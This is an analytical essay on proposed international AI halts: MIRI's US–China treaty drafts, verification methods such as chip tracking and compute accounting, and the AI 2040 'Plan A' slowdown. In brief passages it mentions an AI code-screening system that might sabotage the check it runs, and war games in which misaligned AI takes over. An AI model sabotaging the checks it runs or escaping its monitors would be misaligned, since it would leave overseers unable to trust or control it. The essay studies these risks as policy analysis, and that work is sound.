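Two months earlier, the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had published a different version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It had nearly the same limits on training and chips, but an International Superintelligence Agency would have run the treaty. The agency's structure was borrowed from the OPCW, with a conference of all members, a smaller executive council and a technical secretariat.

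| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Usually by majority, with no vetoes | By consensus |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | May begin if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site |
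| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Exemptions | Two-thirds of the council must agree | Either Council member can veto |
| Amendments | Any member state can block | The Council's consent is enough |
| Budget | All members contribute | Council members contribute |

The September version delegated a lot of power to its agency. If only ten of the fifteen council members attended, the minimum for a valid meeting, six could confirm a new training threshold over the objections of both the United States and China. Neither country seems likely to accept that. If Anyone Builds It acknowledged in its notes that governments might find so much delegation politically impossible, or might doubt that the agency could stay independent of its most powerful members. It mentioned a narrow agreement between the United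 States and China as an alternative, and the November draft took up that idea.

The main advantage of the change is that negotiations could start with only two governments, neither of which would have to submit to a majority of other states. They could also build up to the agreement gradually. MIRI suggests that they begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each starts tracking its own chips. They would then notify each other of major training runs and jointly test ways to verify limits before inviting other countries to join. With only two members, the Council could also respond faster to a technical surprise, if both agreed.

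The November draft also restricts less research. The September draft covered any research to improve the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft covers such research only if it would make substantial progress towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

The change removes a body that could rule against a great power. The fifteen-member council could have approved an inspection in the United States or China by a simple majority. Its findings would also have carried more weight with countries that trust neither government. The November draft still has a technical body, but the Council oversees it, either member can veto its decisions, and much of its evidence would come from American and Chinese intelligence. After UNSCOM's experience in Iraq, other countries would have good reason to doubt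 findings based on such intelligence.

A company in another country would also lose some privacy, because the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments. This could include the company's training code, although inspectors could not take data out of the building.

### Force without prior approval

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group trying to develop superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the agreement. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on data centres. A member with "credible evidence" could act alone, without permission from the Council or the UN. Except in an emergency, it should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

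The article limits how a member may use force. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must try to spare civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The member may not use the attack to overthrow a government or take territory. It must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat has gone. In return, the other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression or retaliate for it.

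Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an attacker would not have to show that its target was close to building it. A single training run costing about a million dollars could therefore formally count as an attempt to destroy humanity. The proportionality requirement should rule out bombing a small company for that, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

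The Council would review each action afterwards. If it found that an attack was unnecessary or badly aimed, it could call for sanctions or make the attacker give up AI hardware. Under the consensus rule, it could punish a smaller country for an unjustified attack, but it could punish the United States or China only if the offender agreed. In the September version, a majority of fifteen could have condemned either of them.

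Scher and colleagues say that states will act to protect themselves regardless of any treaty, so spelling out the conditions for such action makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. The first claim is plausible, since the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 without any such clause. The second depends on someone being able to hold a powerful attacker to those conditions. The Council could not do this, but the promise not to retaliate would still bind everyone else.

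The legal basis for using force is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and the Charter prevails over other treaties when they conflict. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the Charter, but that chapter gives the power to use force to the Security Council, not to individual states. A member might be able to consent in advance to attacks on its own territory, but a country that never signed would not have given that consent.

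The practical precedents for attacking data centres include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025. Inspectors lost access after both. The same could happen after an attack on data centres, and the coalition would then know less about the country it most feared.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests a different comparison, to a military alliance formed by former enemies against an urgent shared threat. This suits the draft better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because an alliance can openly plan to use force and let its strongest members lead. But allies usually agree on who the enemy is, whereas the United States and China would also be each other's most likely targets.

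### Leaving

The agreement would have no end date, though its restrictions could be lifted if developing superintelligence ever becomes safe. A member could withdraw on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of three.

During those twelve months, the country would have to give up its ability to develop dangerous AI. It would send its large chip clusters and the machines that make advanced chips to a place the Council approved, or destroy them. After leaving, it would be subject to the coalition's restrictions on chip sales, and members could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

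Without these terms, a country could join, build up its chip industry under the agreement's protection and then leave with everything it needed. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such terms, and they admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In practice, the exit terms would be strictest for the countries least able to build superintelligence, because the United States and China would be much harder to hold to them than North Korea. If either decided to leave, the other would have to persuade a nuclear power to dismantle its own computing industry. The draft has no rule suspending a departing government's vote on the Council during the notice period, so that government could veto any plan for where its chips should go.

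### What the draft would mean for a third country

France, for example, would have less power under the November version than under the September one. In the September version, its permanent seat on the Security Council would guarantee it a seat on the executive council and let it block any amendment. In the November version, it would have neither unless it negotiated a seat. A French laboratory that wanted to train a model for slightly more than a week on 16 H100s would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse. Scher and colleagues accept that countries like France would join only if it served their interests.

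Each member outside the Council could send a representative to the division that defines restricted research, and could challenge another member's conduct, including its use of force. The Council might also choose some of these members to join its discussions and receive sensitive information.

Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment would give up the most, though they would also have the most to bargain with. The Council would have to approve each sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between two members, so the United States and China could each veto much of the Dutch company ASML's business. Leaving the agreement would be an especially hard choice for South Korea. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology as advanced, including the processors in ordinary phones, so South Korea could lose the factories behind one of its largest industries if it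 left.

Taiwan raises a separate problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could probably not join as a state. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement for chips similar to the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The arrangement would also have to cover sales of chipmaking equipment. The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell this equipment to anyone outside a member state, so without special terms Taiwan might be unable to replace its machines. China would have a veto over those terms, which would give it new power over the most important industry of a territory it claims.

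A country that stayed out would remain legally free to develop AI but would have trouble doing so. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips, and would need the technical body's permission to sell it other advanced chips. It might still rent monitored computing power from abroad, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could cut off this access too. MIRI argues that these controls would make the agreement effective even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition with the chips, factories and cloud services could detect and deter development elsewhere. This argument is convincing as long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips.

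But other countries have little say over AI now. They do not vote on what American or Chinese companies build, and American export controls already limit the advanced chips that dozens of them can buy. If a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, France or South Korea would benefit from a halt even without a vote on its terms. They could also keep using existing models. The terms look much worse to a government that thinks the danger is small, since it would be giving two rivals a permanent say over its computing industry and getting little in return.

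eva b has posted a proposal that accepts the danger but not the leadership of the two superpowers. It argues that middle powers have little control over whether a superpower avoids catastrophe, and cannot rely on one to respect their sovereignty once it has a decisive advantage. They should therefore form their own coalition to deter anyone from building superintelligence, including the United States and China. They could still use the limits and monitoring rules in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, because those articles would work much the same whoever sat on the Council. The difficulty is enforcement, since such a coalition would have to threaten the two countries that MIRI's draft relies on to enforce the ban.

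## How compliance with a halt would be checked

To detect violations of a halt, members of a coalition would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, check what declared chips were computing, and look for forbidden research. Inspectors could begin much of this work today, but most of the tools that would make it less intrusive are still in development.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed verification methods and found that the vast majority needed years of research. It also found that access can often substitute for technology. If a government lets foreign inspectors into its data centres, verification does not have to wait for chips with built-in monitoring. A halt agreed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one agreed after years of preparation, but the later halt would have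 to cover more chips and more capable models.

### Finding the chips that already exist

The US–China draft would make owners declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Governments would compare these declarations with the sales records of chip and server makers, and interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. They could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips into monitored buildings, and none of these measures would need new technology.

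A rival government is harder to check because it might be hiding chips itself. Satellite images can help reveal large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

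The table shows how detection gets harder as clusters shrink, and when states are expected to have registered clusters of each size under the draft's timetable. The training times assume the chips run at peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP | What outsiders can see | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very hard to hide | Day 1 |
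| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually visible to satellites | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Nothing distinctive | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

The last deadline, at the end of the second year, conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100s. A cluster of 99 H100s could finish a banned training run in about four months, long before that deadline.

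Ownership records give a rough idea of how many chips might be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. They expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Those chips are probably spread among many owners, but even the lower figure is thousands of times the draft's limit for an undeclared cluster.

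Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is hiding chips, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They consider finding the chips the weakest step in verification, since every later check works only on chips that have been found. Their detection limit rests on a single study of public information, so intelligence services may be able to detect smaller sites.

Hidden chips would probably wear out slowly. Companies usually replace AI chips after a few years because better ones become available, but a halt that also stopped improvements in chip design would remove that reason. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of an American supercomputing centre where operators replaced only about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. A state that hid chips at the start of a halt might still be able to use most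 of them a decade later.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to track. AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and they need a special kind of fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

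The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for monitoring chip factories. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh or X-ray vehicles as they left. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already monitor AI chip production because, in the worst case, they could shut the few plants involved. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. China, which is building its own chip industry, would have to open its chip factories to American inspectors.

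After a chip leaves the factory, inspectors need to know that it stays where its owner says it is. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that could be ready in about a year. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies, using a secret key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 km away. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

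Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. This is progress since July 2025, when Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave location-reporting chips the lowest grade for readiness. But Avellar and Grunewald write about export controls, which are useful even if they only make smuggling more expensive, whereas a halt would need location checks that a determined government could not defeat. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and the method cannot locate chips that are in transit or disconnected.

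The US Congress is already considering one such check in the Chip Security Act, a proposed part of this year's defence bill that would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Foster has an interest in presenting chip tracking as feasible, but his account is consistent with Nvidia's decision to develop the technology.

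Simpler methods can supplement the electronic ones. Inspectors could pick a chip at random by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby embassy. Visits to data centres are effective, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China, and alleged that the scheme had used dummy machines to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works, in addition to reading its labels.

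### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to distinguish permitted uses, such as running an existing model, from forbidden training. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some to check whether the results matched.

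The method closest to being ready is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions sends only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code. The method would become less effective if researchers found better ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

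A second approach, compute accounting, works like an audit of a company's books. The operator logs everything the chips do, inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, and the time left unverified must be too short for a banned training run. The margin is small. Over a year, a site with 10,000 H100s running at peak speed could perform:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

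The banned amount, 10^24 FLOP, is about 0.3% of the site's capacity, so inspectors would have to account for the other 99.7%, or 99.97% under the draft's lower limit on further training of existing models. Rerunning jobs would also require a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A more ambitious solution is to attach a secure processor to every AI chip to record or restrict what the chip does. The processor would sit inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues were less optimistic. They adopted an estimate of two to five years to develop built-in controls that could resist a capable government with a lot to lose if caught. The estimate was already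 over a year old, but they left it unchanged because they knew of no significant progress. They allowed another one to two years to fit the controls to existing chips, so the controls could be in place between late 2028 and late 2032.

Researchers are also working on instruments that sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap a cluster's network cables and record the traffic for later checking. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for evidence in the electric current that chips draw. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that such methods still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and would have to withstand attacks by states.

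Until they do, a halt would depend mainly on people. The AI Frontiers article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that this would be enough. It says that if inspectors could examine the hardware, question employees and review a company's digital records, hiding a large training run would be like trying to take off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for declared data centres, but inspectors might not know where undeclared ones are. If inspectors could not be sure what declared chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off.

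### Checking people and research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because research needs fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the number that the draft lets anyone own without declaring them. The other methods needed more chips, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret project would therefore become easier to detect as it approached the frontier.

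Scher, who also co-wrote the US–China draft, lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start immediately. Signed statements could too, with several employees from different parts of a company certifying that it is doing no forbidden research, though these would not stop a competent cheat. Methods for monitoring chips need the most development.

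The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers while each researcher's own government watched for misconduct. States would also monitor where these researchers worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. The United States and China would place permanent auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. A domestic precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

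Auditors could not read all the code that a large laboratory writes, so Scher suggests having an AI system screen it and report only possible violations. Inspectors would need proof that the screening took place every time, that nobody tricked the system, and that the system did not sabotage the check. The last condition would be hard to prove if the halt's supporters are right that nobody can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. Inspectors could also examine the larger permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret project would then risk exposing its discoveries if it tested them on a large declared cluster.

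Whistleblowers might be the best source of information on undeclared projects. Under the draft, states would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their family and close associates. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not apply to such reports, and member states would offer asylum and safe travel. The draft does not require payment, because other governments might see it as bribing people to betray their countries. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Asylum and money are less useful to researchers who cannot leave their country, as may be true of those on a secret military project.

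Even imperfect enforcement could slow research a lot. Scher expects that making frontier research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of the previous level, but calls this estimate speculative. Suppose that progress slowed in the same proportion. At a threefold improvement a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls 100-fold in 4.2 years. At a tenth of that pace, it would take:

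ln 100 ÷ (0.1 × ln 3) ≈ 42 years

The fastest pace in Barnett's range is 60-fold a year. At a tenth of that pace, it would take about 11 years. These figures assume that research effort depends on people, whom the law can deter, but AI systems could replace much of the lost effort.

### Inspecting a suspected site

A government that suspected a secret data centre could ask for a challenge inspection. Under Article X of the draft, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

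Twenty inspections are enough to follow up good leads but not to search a country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. The estimate excludes buildings that nobody has labelled as data centres.

The inspection also needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single country that power. Under the draft, the inspected country must also approve the inspectors, which gives it another way to delay. Scher considers an alternative in which a judge whom the host country had agreed to appoint would approve an international search warrant. A government might accept such a judge in advance, though it could not then block individual warrants.

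The draft gives inspectors continuous access to declared data centres, and the Council's veto would not end that access. The veto matters for undeclared sites, where the draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence. Each country would run its own verification programme and also use the technical body's findings. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, and not to conceal anything from them deliberately. The United States and the Soviet Union made the same promises in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

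Intelligence can only partly replace an inspection. Satellite images may reveal a large data center but cannot show what its chips are computing, and they may miss smaller sites. If American intelligence found a suspicious site in China and the Chinese government refused an inspection, the United States would still not know whether the site was violating the halt.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

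Inspectors at a data centre might see medical records, company code or military plans. The draft tries to limit this with supervised access, records of who has looked at what, and a ban on removing data from the building. It would also let states propose more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. But the automated methods are not ready, and a government that wanted to break the agreement would probably use such a site.

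Several designs would reveal only what inspectors need to know. A location check can show which region a chip is in without giving its address. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a secure processor could confirm how much computation a chip had done, or that it had not performed a particular operation. The processor could also identify training data by hashes, short digital fingerprints that do not reveal the data.

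Another approach uses a sealed area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. One government could then test another's model without getting a copy. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. All these designs require governments to trust a device instead of inspectors, and each government would have to be convinced that the other had not tampered with it.

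Scher warns that governments could also use some monitoring tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk is high for software that records everything a scientist types and low for a confidential reporting line.

### When running a model counts as research

The draft's checks concentrate on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models was fairly harmless. Developments in 2026 have made that judgement out of date. In June, Scher wrote that leading companies were trying to automate their own engineering and research, although people remained important. Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. In October, Epoch AI recorded rapid growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which suggests that companies find the models' help valuable,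 though it does not prove that progress is faster.

A shortage of chips might still limit what these models could achieve during a halt. They can suggest ideas quickly, but testing them requires experiments, and inspectors would be monitoring the large clusters. Researchers disagree about how much this would slow automated research. The finding that half of the new methods in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s suggests that the designers of a halt should not rely on a chip shortage to slow it.

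Automating AI research would also make it harder to detect secret projects through the people who work on them. A secret project now needs experts as well as chips, and those experts can talk to an inspector or ask for asylum. Once models can do the research, the project needs little more than chips and a copy of a model.

Controls on inference would be more intrusive than controls on training because they would have to cover much smaller clusters and examine what people use AI for. Inspectors can often recognise training from the traffic between chips, without knowing what the model is learning. But a request to improve a training method produces much the same traffic as a request to improve a shopping website, so a person or program has to read the requests to tell them apart. Scher argues that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. That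 is true of a model working alone, but most requests come from people and include private conversations and business secrets.

AI companies already use automated filters to look for dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to make the filters look for AI research too, but much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that they covered everything. Users might also find ways to get requests past the filters.

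Another option is to let chips run only approved models. Inspectors would not have to read every request, but they would need to know that the approved models could not do forbidden research. Nobody can yet set a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. Chips would also have to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

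Neither option works on chips that inspectors have not found. For declared chips, the draft already requires switching off the hardware when inspectors cannot verify an activity. If states added AI-run research to the list of banned activities before anyone could monitor it reliably, that rule could shut down the everyday AI services the draft was designed to preserve.

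## AI 2040: a joint slowdown in place of a halt

The main alternative to a halt would let AI research continue, but in public view and at a pace that the United States and China agree on. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes this approach in a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that superintelligence would cause human extinction or leave a few people permanently in power. The new scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

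In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said he and his co-authors put the chance that governments will follow Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%. Even if governments adopted it, he saw roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He prefers it because he thinks the likely alternatives are worse.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that its American government makes only good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests. The scenario can therefore show how the parts of the plan fit together, but not whether a real government would carry it out well.

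### What the deal would limit

The deal would ban an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would still train and sell new models, up to a ceiling on capability. According to Alexander, the United States and China would raise that ceiling together, at the same rate. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

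| Year in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal and stop AI development for about six months while they set up monitoring |
| Early 2030s | Development resumes under a rising ceiling |
| 2032–33 | Economic output grows by about 85% a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession, and governments stop raising the ceiling |
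| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs |
| 2040 | Researchers have solved the main safety problems, and AI advances to superintelligence |

The second stop is at the level of top human experts because Kokotajlo thinks people could probably control such systems, even if the systems' goals were slightly wrong. The systems would run in closed data centres, where other AI systems would monitor everything they did. The expert-level systems would also be capable enough to help with alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. If alignment remained unsolved, governments could extend the stop indefinitely.

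The economy would keep growing during this stop. AI that can do an expert's job is in effect a worker that a company can copy, so the number of workers would grow as fast as factories could make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. In the scenario, governments find this too disruptive and limit growth to about one doubling a year. They cap total compute and robots, let companies trade permits, and pay the proceeds to citizens, starting at $25,000 per person in 2033. At one doubling a year, the economy would be about 1,000 times larger after a decade, so the plan is a slowdown only compared with what AI 2040 expects otherwise. These figures are highly speculative, because no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast.

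### Tracking the chips

The United States and China would each need to know where the other's chips were. They would order factories to sell only to licensed customers, and would trace and inspect existing chips much as under the US–China draft. Alexander reports that the group expects the two countries to find 98.5% of these chips. That seems optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 5%, to remain unaccounted for.

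Plan A can tolerate hidden chips better than a halt can. If everyone else has stopped, even a slow secret project will eventually get ahead. Under Plan A, the declared projects would keep advancing, and governments could adjust the pace to keep them in front. The group calculates that a state secretly using 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. But the team's follow-up post, *Plan A*, calls its modelling of secret projects a best guess. A hidden share of 5% would give the secret project more than three times as many chips.

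Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to get there in months, and so should fear the present race even more. This is a good argument against continuing the race, but if a small secret project could move that fast, Plan A would probably fail too.

Alexander said the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. If governments were in a hurry, inspectors could instead check that existing chips were switched off and cold. A crash programme to build monitored data centres would take another six to 18 months, during which people would lose most AI services.

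### Publishing the research

Plan A's most unusual requirement is "total research transparency". Data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity in real time, including how each model was designed, trained and made safe. Data centres that serve customers would keep conversations private. Companies would keep their models' weights secret so that terrorists could not download a model and remove its safeguards.

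Publication would let safety researchers everywhere study the leading systems. It would also help outsiders notice if a company had trained its models to favour a political candidate, or if a president had secretly made them loyal to himself. Rival companies would have a reason to look for dangerous work and report it, so regulators would not have to rely on what a company told them.

Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He would accept outside auditors as a fallback, but worries that companies or governments could corrupt or deceive them. Public logs would also avoid one of UNSCOM's problems in Iraq, because no government could keep the evidence to itself. Inspectors would still have to make sure the logs were complete.

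The drawback of full transparency is that everyone would learn how to build the best models. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China, although he assumes that Chinese intelligence already gets much of the information. He thinks full transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

The openness proposed in AI 2040 is meant to spread power as well as knowledge. If companies can copy each other's methods and nobody can race ahead, several companies in several countries should reach similar levels of capability. Other countries would join the United States and China in a Consortium and get access to the AI systems, a share of the wealth and some of the data centres, but Alexander describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

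AI 2040 also proposes making the build-up of chips reversible, because a larger stock of chips would make any later race faster. If the deal collapsed, each side could disable or destroy the other's new data centres, either because it held remote off-switches or because the data centres stood in third countries such as Mongolia and Canada.

### Why choosing a pace is more than restraint

A body whose only mandate is to restrain AI development tells people what they may not do. Plan A's governments would also steer the technology by deciding how fast AI improves and which methods developers use.

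These decisions would create winners and losers. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, explains that companies would publish new algorithms and the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A ban on one company's method could hand its market to a competitor. The same is true of countries. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would have risen by a factor of:

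(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3

A halt also favours some parties over others, because it tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. After that, however, governments only have to keep the limit effective. Under Plan A, they would have to keep deciding how far to raise the limit, and each decision could favour someone again.

It is also unclear who would decide. Alexander describes a ceiling that two governments raise together, but Kokotajlo says there would be no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and argue with other countries about theirs. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, governments would see all the research, discuss anything that worried them and possibly agree on a ban.

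Kokotajlo's example is a Chinese company that finds a way for models to keep learning on the job, which would break many existing safety methods. If China's regulator allowed this, the United States could complain, impose tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy China's new computing power and expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo accepts that frightening work would probably go ahead if it wasn't dangerous enough to justify that last resort. In a dispute, the less cautious government would therefore set the pace of AI development until the other was willing to accept enormous losses to stop it.

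In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman asks who would set the capability thresholds, keep the technological lead and inspect military sites. Friedman argues that a shared fear of AI would not settle these questions. The joint slowdown would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington might refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Kokotajlo answers that the two sides can bargain. In the scenario, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in compute, though he has no strong opinion about the exact terms. This leaves Friedman's main question open, because the governments would disagree about the terms.

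Kokotajlo is more confident about the danger of dictatorship. When the interviewer suggested that Plan A might help a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo called this "totally false". He argued that a six-month lead is much less useful for seizing power when nobody can turn it into an intelligence explosion, and that transparency makes secret control of AI harder. He acknowledged that these measures would not be enough. In one of the group's war games, the players solved alignment, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

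Both of Kokotajlo's arguments are reasonable, but they mostly concern power that someone seizes or uses in secret. The American and Chinese governments would openly hold power over the pace of AI development. Published logs would let a country like Brazil see what the two governments had allowed, but not vote on it.

### Is a full stop better?

The group takes a full stop seriously. "AI 2040" includes one as "Plan S", which would keep existing models running and ban new ones, as the US–China draft largely would. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, a co-author wrote that this plan "might even be better than Plan A".

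AI 2040 favors Plan A mainly on the expectation that any deal will eventually break down. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Alexander also expects chips and algorithms to improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous model, at which point neither side could verify the other's compliance. AI 2040 therefore proposes using the time before a deal breaks down to solve alignment, within a decade or two.

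Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this alone in ten years. He thinks it might take only a few years with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. AI 2040 also seeks the economic benefits of more capable AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor.

In about ten of the group's hundred or so war games, the United States and China already wanted a deal like Plan A at the start, and these games went better than the others on average. In about two games, players limited compute without requiring transparency and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. This is only weak evidence that a halt would fail in the same way, because the outcomes depended on what the players believed about AI.

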